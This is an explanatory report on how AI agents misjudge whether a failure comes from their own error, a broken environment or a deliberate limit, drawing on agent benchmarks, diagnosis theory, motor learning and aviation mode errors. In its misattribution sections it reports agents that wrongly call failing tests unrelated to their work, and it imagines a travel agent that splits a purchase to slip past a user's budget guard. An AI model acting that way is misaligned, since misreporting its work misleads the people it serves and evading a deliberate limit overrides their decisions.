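# How AI agents misjudge the cause of a failure and repair the wrong thing

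## What an agent sees when something fails

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. A coding agent edits files and runs tests, while other agents query databases, book travel or watch share prices. These actions often fail, and the agent then has to decide whether it made a mistake or something outside it broke. The feedback often doesn't show which. Misattribution means acting on a wrong belief about what caused a failure. It can lead an agent to edit sound work, repeat a call that cannot succeed, build on bad data or damage the system it is working on.

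Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that saves invoices with the wrong total. The agent finds the faulty function, writes a correct patch and runs the tests. Eleven tests fail because they need a database, and the test machine has the wrong network address for it. Several of the error traces include the function the agent just edited, because that function writes to the database. The agent concludes from the failures that its patch is wrong and starts to rewrite it. No rewrite can help, because these tests would fail on any version of the code, including the one before the patch. After a few rounds, the agent may well have replaced a correct patch with a wrong one.

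*SWE-Next* (2026), a collection of programming tasks for agents, includes a recorded run in which an agent edited the source of pex, a Python packaging tool, and reran the tests. One of the target tests still failed because the machine's Python interpreter lacked a module called contextvars. The test could not run properly without that module, so whether the edit was right remains unknown.

### The agent loop

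In these cases, the model reaches the database or the test machine only through the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and determines what text it sees next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "run the tests". After each tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final message for the user.

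An agent sees a failure as more text appended to its history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) states that when a tool fails, "nothing else happens". The model then chooses its next action from the words in that history.

Whoever wrote the tool also wrote the error message that the agent sees. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers, a failed weather lookup returns a flag that marks the result as an error, along with a line of text about a connection error. The text identifies the weather service as unavailable, which is about as helpful as an error message gets. The rules would also allow a tool to return only "failed", though the guide advises against it. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes the message text as "the only thing the model has to work with".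 The protocol's *Errors* page also separates tool errors, which the model can read, from protocol errors, which the surrounding application handles and the model never sees.

Coding agents get relatively clear signs of failure. Commands return an exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure, and failing tests print a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts this with robots, for which judging whether a single action worked is still an open problem. But a stack trace only shows where a program stopped. In the invoice case, the wrong network address is in a configuration file, which would not appear in any stack trace.

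An agent can investigate a failure only as far as its access allows. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that could read all the code and run every test in development, but had only a narrow view of the live system. It could work out from the code what might happen, but needed data from the live system to learn what had happened. It wrote database queries for a person to run, and by the time an answer came back, a short-lived lock on the database could already have gone.

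### Three sources of failure

An agent's own error is a failure caused by its choice of action or the content of that action, such as a wrong patch, a misspelt file name or a query against the wrong table. An environment fault is a failure that would have happened even if the agent had acted correctly, because something outside the agent was broken or misconfigured. "Environment" covers everything beyond the model's own choices, including tools, services, files, test machinery and the harness itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists broken dependencies, outdated test data and mismatched permissions among the things that can make a correct action look defective.

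The third source is a deliberate limit that blocks an action and works as intended. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that proposes a purchase over the budget its user gave it, and a guard that blocks the purchase. The database agent above worked under a similar limit, because its queries went through a read-only channel that could not restart anything. Some harnesses announce such limits in advance. Codex, as Bolin explains, starts each conversation with a text that lists the folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The agent discovers other limits only when it runs into them.

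The remedy depends on the source of the failure. If the agent made the error, it changes what it did. If the environment is at fault, changing the work doesn't help; *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work inside a code editor, describes the fix for such failures as operational and outside the code repository. If the failure comes from a deliberate limit, nothing needs repair, though the person who set the limit may agree to lift it.

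Failures do not always fit a single category. An agent may break the test machine's configuration and, much later in the run, see a correct patch fail its tests as a result. That failure is an environment fault, since no patch would pass, but the agent caused it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* allows for such cases by letting a reviewer assign a primary cause and contributing ones.

### Explicit or silent, transient or persistent

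Researchers who test agents by deliberately breaking their tools classify the faults in two ways, though their terms vary. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls faults explicit or implicit, and transient or permanent. This report uses "silent" instead of "implicit" and "persistent" instead of "permanent".

An explicit fault returns an error message. HTTP, the web's protocol, has numbered codes for many of these faults, such as 404 for something not found and 429 for too many requests. A silent fault returns no error, but the output is either missing or plausible but wrong. Zhu and colleagues mention a shop's stock count that comes back negative because an inventory update is late. The reply has the right format and arrives on time, and an agent that does not question the negative count will use it in its next calculation.

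A transient fault clears if the agent waits or retries, as a dropped connection usually does. A persistent fault, such as the wrong database address in the invoice case, remains however many times the agent reruns the tests. Zhu and colleagues count a response to a persistent fault as successful if the agent takes another route to the goal or, when there is none, stops cleanly.

Agents can notice an explicit fault by reading the result, but it is harder to tell whether the fault is transient, because that depends on what happens next. "Connection refused" could mean that a database is restarting and will be back in ten seconds, or that its address is wrong. Silent faults can also be transient or persistent. The negative stock count may correct itself once the update arrives, but a currency service stuck on last month's rates will return the same believable figure at every call, so calling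 it again only adds false confidence.

An agent's own errors can be silent too. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which the agent tried to change into a project's folder and the command did not take it there. The command printed nothing, just as it does when it works, so the agent assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared when the agent tried to save the finished work to the project's version history.

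### The right next action

An agent can know the source of a failure and still not know what to do about it. Woo and colleagues, who studied how the delivery of an error report changes a model's next step, sort errors by the action each one requires.

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | HTTP 503, service unavailable | Retry the same call |
| Fixable | A required argument left empty | Correct the call and send it again |
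| Unrecoverable | HTTP 403, forbidden | Stop and report to the user |
| Ambiguous | A non-zero exit code with no explanation | Investigate |

HTTP 503 is the standard example of a transient error. An older version of the HTTP standard, which Chapweske (2005) quoted on a mailing list for web developers, attributes it to temporary overload or maintenance and lets the server state how long the client should wait. An agent that receives a 503 while fetching data has no reason to change its request. If it does change the request and the next attempt succeeds, it may wrongly conclude that the change fixed the problem.

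When an error is fixable, the message identifies what to change. Woo and colleagues give the example of a file-editing tool that replaces one string with another and rejects a call because the string to be replaced is empty. Repeating the same call would always fail, but the agent has no reason to give up, since the message names the argument to change. The Model Context Protocol's designers decided to send errors like this, caused by invalid arguments, to the model rather than to the surrounding software. The protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that a model that can read the error message can correct itself without human help.

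HTTP 403 means that the server understood the request and refused it. According to MDN's reference page *403 Forbidden*, clients should expect the same refusal if they repeat the request unchanged, and logging in again makes no difference. The agent cannot grant itself permission, so it should stop and explain. MDN also notes that an owner who wants to hide the existence of a resource may return 404 instead, which makes a deliberate refusal look the same as a missing page.

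A bare non-zero exit code and a missing file are both ambiguous. Woo and colleagues assign neither a single correct action, because the agent might need to try another path, run another command or report to the user. An exit code of 1 from a test run can mean that the tool worked and the tests found a bug, or that the tests never started. The agent has to find out which before it changes anything, ideally with a control test, a check that gives different results for different causes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one failing test eight times, filtering the output in different ways, and learned little. It then set its own changes aside with the version-control command git stash, reran the test and identified a problem with the environment.

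Accompanying text often resolves the ambiguity. In a deployment trace that *TraceDance* (2026) reproduces, an agent told to watch three share prices tried to install a software library and got exit code 1. The error was fixable because it came with a message that the machine's Python installation was "externally managed" and advice to use a virtual environment, a separate folder for a project's own libraries.

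Timeouts need separate care because they look transient, which makes a retry seem reasonable. A timeout shows only that no answer came back in time; the request may have succeeded and the reply been lost. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a request to open a support ticket or pay a bill may open a second ticket or pay the bill twice. Jarmak therefore wants an agent system to treat the outcome of such a call as uncertain and to check the outside system's state before it sends the request again. Even then, a late reply to the first request can arrive after the second has gone out.

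### Four forms of misattribution

A trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results, reliably shows what the agent did next, but an observer cannot directly see what the agent believed caused the failure. The same action can follow from different beliefs. The agent that rewrites the invoice patch may think the patch is wrong, or it may have understood that the database is down and be rewriting the code to work without a database. Sometimes the agent writes out a diagnosis, which helps, but many traces contain only the action.

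Agents sometimes blame themselves for an environment fault, as in the invoice case, and damage work that was sound. Some developers try to prevent this through the agent's instructions. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which a coding agent revises its patch after a failed check, includes a reminder in its prompt that an environment or infrastructure error "does not establish a source-code defect". The prompt also lets the agent submit its patch unchanged if it concludes that the test is wrong.

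Agents also make the reverse mistake and blame the environment for their own errors. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, some agents finish a stage with a failing test and say that the failure is unrelated to their work or predates it. They seldom run the test on the stage's starting code to check whether it failed before. Some of these claims may be true, but if the agent also worked on earlier stages, it may have caused the failure then.

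An agent may also be right that the failure comes from its environment but misidentify the fault. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a sandbox, the sealed-off workspace in which a coding agent runs its commands, rejects two requests and then recovers. Some agents hand the task back to a human at that point, as if the temporary fault were persistent, although they could still have completed the repair. In a case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent tried to create a shared folder using sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply "sudo: not found". The program was missing from the machine, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else, where it did not satisfy the task. Later output in the trace lists the administrator account as the new folder's owner, so the agent very probably had the rights it thought it lacked.

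Finally, an agent may treat a deliberate limit as a fault. When the guard blocks the travel agent's purchase, the agent could conclude that the payment tool is broken, then retry, split the purchase into smaller sums or look for another way to pay. These would be sensible responses to a broken tool, but here they would be attempts to get around a decision the user made deliberately.

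## Working out whose fault a failure is

The invoice agent's eleven failed tests could come from a wrong patch or a broken test machine. The agent can only judge how probable each cause is and revise that judgement as new results come in. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of each revision. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one cause divided by the probability of the other:

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid O)}$$

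E stands for an environment fault, O for the agent's own error and D for the new result. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result would be under each cause. If the result is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the logarithm of this rule to check whether language models update their beliefs in games as much as the evidence warrants.

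### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. After the first failed test, the agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to its own error and 0.25 to an environment fault. If the error is its own, each new repair fails with probability 0.4. If the environment is at fault, every repair fails. A failed repair is therefore 2.5 times as likely under an environment fault, so each one multiplies the odds of an environment fault by 2.5. The probability of an environment fault rises from 0.25 to 0.45 after one failed repair, 0.68 after two and 0.84 after three.

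As a control, the agent could run the same tests on the code from before its patch. Suppose these tests fail with probability 0.95 if the environment is at fault and 0.05 otherwise. A failure then multiplies the odds of an environment fault by 19, and a pass divides them by 19.

| What the agent has seen since the first failure | Probability of an environment fault | Chance that the next fresh repair works |
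|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| One failed repair | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Two failed repairs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Three failed repairs | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| One failed control test | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| One passed control test | 0.02 | 0.59 |

One failed control test is about as strong a sign as three failed repairs that the fault lies outside the agent's work. The test also leaves the patch unchanged, whereas each repair could break a correct patch. A pass is just as useful, because it gives the agent good reason to look for the fault in its own work.

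Only tests that should pass on the unchanged code can serve as a control. A test that exposes the original invoice bug will fail on that code whatever the state of the machine. Even suitable tests will sometimes fail for an unrelated reason, such as already being broken, so the example allows a 0.05 chance of failure on a healthy machine.

If the control test fails too, the agent still can't tell whether the environment is broken or deliberately restricted, for example because someone cut the test machine off from the network on purpose. The agent may also have caused the failure itself by damaging the machine's configuration earlier, since setting the patch aside with git stash restores the project's files but not the machine's configuration.

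These calculations give the belief that the evidence supports, but an agent's actual belief may be quite different. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs from text in the prompt. It also concluded that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates, so an agent that can run code might do better to calculate the odds than to estimate them.

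### Repairs that teach nothing

The probability rises from 0.25 to 0.84 only if each repair is a fresh attempt, with its own 0.6 chance of success if the agent is at fault. Suppose instead that the agent rewrites the invoice function in a different style but keeps the same wrong assumption about tax. This repair fails if the patch is at fault, because the assumption is still there, and it also fails if the database is at fault, because the database is still unreachable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of an environment fault stays at 0.25 however many times the agent tries this.

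When an agent's first repair fails, the probability that the fault lies outside the code it is repairing rises to 0.45. If the agent resubmits the same repair with new variable names and it fails again, the probability stays at 0.45. Most real attempts are probably neither entirely new nor identical to earlier ones, since the same model writes them all after reading much the same history. If the second repair shares most of the first one's reasoning and has only a 0.1 chance of working when the fault is in that code, its failure raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.48.

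The number of failed repairs is a poor measure of what an agent has learned. In a repair loop, an agent keeps attempting corrections without changing its belief about the cause, and it can do this for a long time while producing almost no evidence against that belief. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study by Bouzenia and colleagues that found loops of repeated actions among 120 recorded runs. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and count fifty versions of one bad repair as fifty pieces of evidence that the machine is broken.

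### Which parts could be broken

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, treated finding the faulty parts of a system, such as a circuit, as a problem in logic. His theory needs a list of the system's parts, a description of how the system behaves when they all work, and an observation of the system. If the observation contradicts the assumption that every part works, at least one part must be faulty. Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of parts whose failure would remove the contradiction if every other part worked.

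His main example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, a faulty adder gets both output digits wrong. One particular gate could account for both errors by itself, and so could either of two pairs of gates. These three sets are the only diagnoses.

Reiter's method first collects conflict sets, which are groups of parts that cannot all be working. It then finds the smallest sets that include at least one part from every conflict set, and each of these is a possible explanation. In the invoice case, the first failed test gives a conflict set of the patch, the test, the database address and the database server, any one of which could explain the failure. If the control test also fails, it gives a second conflict set, with the old code in place of the patch. The test, the address or the server could each explain both failures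 on its own, but the patch could do so only if the old code is also broken. If the agent then tries to connect to the database without running any of the project's code, and that fails too, only the address or the server could explain all three failures on its own.

Reiter also showed that a measurement adds no information if its result contradicts none of the remaining diagnoses. The restyled invoice patch is an example because it could fail under every diagnosis on the list.

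A minimal diagnosis may omit a real fault. The database address and the patch may both be wrong, but that pair is not a minimal diagnosis, because the address alone explains the failures. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026), which restates the theory, states that when the description covers only normal behaviour, any larger set that contains a minimal diagnosis is also possible. An agent that has corrected the address therefore still has to run the tests on its patch. The worked example leaves out this possibility because it treats the two causes as exclusive. Reiter's procedure for finding diagnoses could miss some of them. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson gave a revised version with a proof in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*.

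The theory requires two things that an agent may not have. One is a description of normal behaviour. Describing five logic gates takes about a page, but hardly anyone writes a complete description of a test machine. Reiter contrasted his approach with an "experiential" one, which relies on experts' rules of thumb, for instance that a certain symptom comes from a certain fault in 90% of cases. A language model trained on many error messages and their solutions is probably closer to the experiential approach. It may recognise a common failure at once but have no way to work through an unusual one.

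The theory also needs a complete list of the parts that might fail. Reiter acknowledged that it could not handle bridge faults, in which an unwanted connection forms between two wires, because the connection is not on the list. In the pex run, the test failed because a Python module was missing. An agent that considers only its patch and the test as possible causes would never find that explanation, however carefully it reasoned. In Bayesian terms, it has given the true cause a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

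### Choosing the next measurement

Reiter's diagnoses are either possible or impossible. In the same year, de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, added the probability that each part fails and used it to decide what to measure next. In their example circuit of three multipliers and two adders, one output reads 10 when it should read 12. Either of two faulty parts, a multiplier or the adder it feeds, could cause this alone. The best next measurement is the value on the wire between them, because no other reading shows which of the two is faulty.

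Their general rule is to pick the measurement that leaves the least uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit when two causes are equally probable and zero when the cause is certain. The agent in the worked example starts with 0.81 bits. A fresh repair would reduce this to 0.55 bits on average, and the control test to 0.25.

It is still reasonable for an agent to try one repair before the control test if repairs take little effort and are easy to undo. A repair has a 0.45 chance of ending the problem, while a control test repairs nothing. After one or two failed attempts, the case for another is much weaker, as the last column of the table shows.

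Language-model agents don't seem to follow the rule closely. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments on 43 organisms whose true dynamics were known to the researchers but not to the agents. The agents chose experiments that could separate the rival explanations about 24% of the time, only slightly more often than random selection. They usually came across evidence that could separate them anyway, with a median of 16 experiments still to run, but made little use of it. One agent tested a suspected cause in three directions and still settled on it 14 experiments later. The researchers used knowledge the agents lacked to identify the useful experiments, so the comparison is strict, but that is less of an excuse for the agents' failure to use evidence they already had.

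*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) had agents diagnose a simulated appliance. In roughly half of all turns, the agents chose an action likely to confirm their existing hypothesis, even though the game gave them separate feedback on whether it was correct. They were more likely to try to refute a hypothesis when they were very uncertain at the start. A language model classified the actions, so the figure is approximate.

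### Faults that come and go

Agents can't rely on two assumptions that de Kleer and Williams made, that measuring a system doesn't change it and that its faults persist. A test run may leave rows in a database, and a repeated request may open a second support ticket. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Function Calling* that an agent also can't see directly whether an error is transient.

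A transient fault can make a control test misleading. Suppose the database was restarting when the patched code failed its tests, but was back up when the agent tested the unchanged code, which passed. The agent then lowers the probability of an environment fault to 0.02 and starts rewriting a correct patch. Its arithmetic is right, but the figure of 0.95 holds only if the fault is still present during the control test. If half of all environment faults clear before then, a pass should leave the probability at about 0.15.

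A better precaution is to run the patched code again straight after the control test. If it now passes, the agent has nothing to repair. If it fails while the unchanged code passes, the patch is the more likely cause. Coincidence becomes less plausible each time the agent alternates the two versions and gets the same results.

When a fault is intermittent, a test may have to be repeated many times before a part can be ruled out. For circuits, de Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* gives each part a second probability, the chance that it works correctly when observed even though it is faulty. In one example, one of two parts in series is faulty but works 90% of the time. Ruling out the first part with less than a 1% risk of error takes about 44 correct readings in a row. At ten minutes per test run, that would take an agent more than seven hours. In a benchmark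 circuit of 160 gates, de Kleer's method needed on average 5.5 measurements to find a persistent fault and 94 to find an intermittent one, with a 10% risk of error allowed.

These theories also take each observation at face value, and an agent's observations are mostly messages from tools. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,074 runs in which an agent had declared its task done. In 393 of them, the system held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed to the agent as set. The message correctly reported the write but gave no evidence that the value was right.

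### The body or the world

People solve a similar problem every time a movement goes wrong. If someone throws a stone with their right arm and it lands short, the stone may be heavier or the arm weaker than they thought. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) uses this example to explain why the cause also matters for later movements. If the stone is heavy, the thrower should throw it harder with either arm. If the right arm is weak, they should put more effort into everything they do with that arm, but not the left.

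The same holds for agents. If the invoice patch is wrong, the agent only has to change the patch, but if the database address is wrong, every other result that depended on the database is suspect too, perhaps including an earlier failure that the agent has already tried to fix.

Berniker and Kording built a model that uses Bayesian inference to divide the blame for each error between the body and the world. A source gets more of the blame if it explains the error well and if the model's initial estimate of it was more uncertain. They set the uncertainty about the world at 0.4 times the uncertainty about the body, so when both explain an error equally well, the body gets most of the blame.

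Berniker and Kording tested this against published studies of reaching. In one, people learned to reach accurately in a rotating room and then used the other arm. The simulated movements differed from the recorded ones by 3.8 millimetres on average, compared with 10.0 when all the error was attributed to the world and 16.7 when it was all attributed to the body. In another study, a weight on the arm disturbed the movement, and the model was only slightly more accurate than the world-only version, at 16.5 millimetres against 17.3. These results are only suggestive, because Berniker and Kording chose the value of 0.4 to fit the same data and had to spin the simulated room at five times the real speed. Separate support comes from people who adapted to a robot's pushes and then let go of its handle. They kept correcting for the pushes, as they would if they had attributed part of the error to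 their own arm.

The model depends on a sensible starting belief about how much the body and the world vary. People have a lifetime of experience with the same arms, but an agent often starts in a workspace it has never used, with no record of how often the machine breaks. The starting belief matters a great deal. If the agent in the worked example had begun with a probability of 0.05 for an environment fault instead of 0.25, the failed control test would have raised it only to 0.50.

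It is unclear whether a language model's general knowledge can fill this gap. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that prior knowledge helped models on average but was unreliable. The models' stated beliefs changed most at the first step, which overwrote most of what they had started with. The contrast with the agent that kept the same suspect through 14 more experiments suggests that how readily a model revises its beliefs depends on the task.

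A lesson about one environment may also be wrong for the next. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances*, a follow-up to Berniker and Kording's work, added the probability that a known disturbance applies in the current situation. The model estimates this by comparing the actual movement with the movement expected without the disturbance. An agent that found the database down in one workspace would need a similar check before it blamed the database in another.

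People also have the advantage of being able to discount errors in their own movements. In *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, Kim, Chua and Hu (2025) had 16 adults move a cursor to a target and secretly rotated the cursor's path by two or four degrees on some trials. On the next reach, the participants corrected for about 60% of the imposed rotation but almost none of the random error in their own movement, although the two were of similar size. The researchers propose that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, uses it to predict where the hand will go, including any random error, and then subtracts that error from the total.

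An agent has a record of its command but may not have predicted the result. Before running the tests, it could write down a prediction, for instance that the invoice tests should now pass and the other database tests should be unaffected. If tests unrelated to invoices then fail as well, the agent has a reason to check the database before changing the patch.

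## Mode errors in people and in agents

Sometimes an agent's mistake comes before any failure, when it acts on a false belief about the state of the system it is using. When people do this, psychologists call it a mode error. The person takes an action that would be right if the system were in a different state. For example, someone who types a password with Caps Lock on presses the right keys, but the computer rejects the result. If they don't notice the Caps Lock light, they may wrongly conclude that they have forgotten the password and reset it.

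### Misjudging the situation

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 slips, which he defined as actions a person performs without intending to. In his theory, people form a general intention, such as driving home, and learned routines then handle the details when their conditions seem to be met. Slips can arise while the person forms the intention, or later, when the wrong routine becomes active or a routine starts at the wrong time.

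Norman classed mode errors as errors in forming an intention. The person misjudges the situation and then does what would suit the situation they think they are in. His example is an experimental text editor that treated keystrokes either as text or as commands, depending on its mode. Anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode lost the whole manuscript and could not undo the loss.

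He classifies errors of habit separately. Someone who means to stop at the fish store may drive straight home because that route is more familiar. This driver has no false belief about the car or the road, whereas the user who typed "edit" was wrong about the editor's state, which was not displayed clearly enough.

### Automation that works in silence

Norman's later paper, *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), argued that people were blaming automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could do no more, and by then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

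The crew could in principle have noticed the problem earlier, because an autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, but a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss. In another of Norman's cases, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak, and the pilots noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation of this incident in a simulator, the engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report on the original flight.

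Norman reasoned that if a first officer had been flying by hand in place of the autopilot, the officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for a reason. Norman also described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The first officer didn't realise the captain had become incapacitated, because this captain hardly ever answered calls anyway. Silence was almost as likely from a healthy captain as from an incapacitated one, so by Bayes' rule it was weak evidence that anything was wrong.

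These cases make Norman's explanation plausible, but they don't measure how much difference better feedback would make. He wanted something closer to the informal talk of a good crew, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He didn't think more alarms would solve the problem, because crews already had too many unreliable ones.

### Modes that change without a command

Early machines changed mode only when a person switched them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied a harder case, the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. It can fly a programmed route and switch modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. If a pilot sets too steep a climb, the system switches modes to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb may change sharply even though nobody in the cockpit has touched anything.

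Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The replies included 28 reports of surprise at mode changes the pilots had not commanded. With so few replies, the survey can't show how common such surprises were, but it helped the researchers design a simulated flight to provoke them.

Twenty pilots flew the simulation, which took about an hour and followed a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, and six had almost finished training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder:

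| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step, disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predicting the two main mode displays during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode late in the descent | 3 of 20 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |

The omission in the first row matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle raises the power again after the pilot reduces it. One of the four pilots who included the step thought it was just standard procedure. The researchers asked about this situation before takeoff instead of staging it, so the result measures what pilots knew and remembered, and some might have done better or worse on a real runway.

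Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. The researchers did not time them precisely, but concluded that removing a marking is a poor way to signal a fault.

Another common mistake was to enter a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The pilots believed they had given an instruction and were surprised when the aircraft didn't follow it.

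Sarter and Woods blamed both weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' knowledge. The two are hard to separate, since a pilot who can't see what the system is doing will also struggle to learn how it works. Three pilots could explain the automatic throttle after the flight but had not applied that knowledge to the abandoned takeoff. Others had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The study had no comparison group with better displays, so it can't show how many errors better displays would have prevented.

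A later review, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), reported that crews seldom discover a misunderstanding from the displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover. Such surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it and it gives weak feedback.

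### The Bangalore crash

Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. To hold the chosen speed without power, the aircraft descended much too fast and hit the ground short of the runway. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

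A pilot can select open descent directly or enter it indirectly, for example by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. Sarter and Woods think this is what happened, and that the pilot did not check the display because the mode change was unexpected.

The evidence for a mode error here is suggestive but incomplete. Sarter and Woods rely on a report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, which drew on data from the crash investigation. Those data can show how the crew had configured the aircraft, but it is an inference that the pilot didn't know which mode was active. A pilot who knowingly chose open descent and misjudged its effect could have flown the same path, which would have been a different kind of error.

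### A pedal and a pink screen

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested whether feedback reduces mode errors. They used a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the same key can move the cursor or type a letter, depending on the mode. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve beginners had to insert the string "errorerror" after every capitalised word in a document. Another computer beeped every few seconds, and they had to stop editing and click a number on its screen, which made it easy to lose track of the editor's mode.

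Each participant used four versions of the editor. In two of them, one key switched to insert mode and the Escape key switched back. In the other two, the editor stayed in insert mode only while the participant held down a foot pedal. One version of each kind also turned the whole screen dark pink during insert mode.

Both forms of feedback reduced mode errors, and the pedal seemed to help more. It accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, against 4.1% to 4.8% for the pink screen. The pedal also helped participants resume editing faster after an interruption, while the pink screen made no difference. Sellen and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on the design of each signal, and that a flashing screen might have been harder to overlook.

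The figures are ranges because it was unclear how to count extra presses of Escape. Experienced users often pressed it when they were already out of insert mode, to make sure. This was harmless and probably a sensible precaution, so Sellen and colleagues analysed the data both with and without these presses.

The pedal might have helped only because it left the hands free. To test this, a second experiment with 15 experienced users added a latching pedal, which switched the mode at one press and switched it back at the next. Users made fewer errors with the pedal they had to hold down than with either the latching pedal or the keyboard. The latching pedal produced fewer errors than the keyboard only when the count included the extra presses of Escape, so using a foot was not enough by itself.

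Sellen and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of holding the pedal. Muscle tension lasts exactly as long as the mode does, and users can feel it before they press the next key. Tension in the leg is harder to ignore than a pink screen, especially when users are busy reading the text on the screen. Sellen and colleagues expect the same difference between holding down Shift and switching on Caps Lock. They did not establish whether the active effort matters or only the feeling of pressure, and they suggest a further test in which a device presses on the user's arm throughout the mode.

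### An agent in the wrong folder

In the run that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent made something very like a mode error when it built a website in the wrong folder. The run used GPT-5, a 2025 model, on a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The silent command came at step 2, when the agent searched for the project's repository, the folder tracked by the version-control program Git, and tried to move into it.

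At step 6, the agent asked Git for the current branch and tried to create a new one, and again got no output. The first error, "not a git repository", came only at step 23, after 16 steps of writing pages. Each command to save a page would have been correct inside the repository, but the agent was working outside it.

The search at step 2 may have found nothing, and the command would then have moved the shell to the folder it was already in. That would have succeeded with no output and an exit code of zero, so checking the exit code would not have revealed the problem. The lack of output, like the Cape Cod captain's silence, was about equally likely whether things had gone well or badly.

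The lack of output at step 6 is stranger, because Git normally prints a message whether it creates a branch or fails to. Either the message never reached the agent or the published trace omits it. If the agent saw no message, that absence was a clue it missed, much as the pilots missed the disappearance of the glideslope markings.

The eventual error message was accurate but easy to misread. An agent that still believed it was in the right folder might conclude that the repository was missing or damaged and create a new one in the current folder. This would clear the Git error but leave the website in the wrong place.

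### The modes an agent works in

The working directory, the folder in which an agent's commands take effect, is only one of several states that can change what an action does:

| State | Action | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Save a page under a short file name | Adds it to the project, or leaves a stray file elsewhere |
| Login | List all customers | Returns every customer, or only those the account may see |
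| Branch | Commit a change | Adds it to an experiment, or to the version that will go to customers |
| Sandbox or live system | Delete all orders | Clears test data, or destroys real records |

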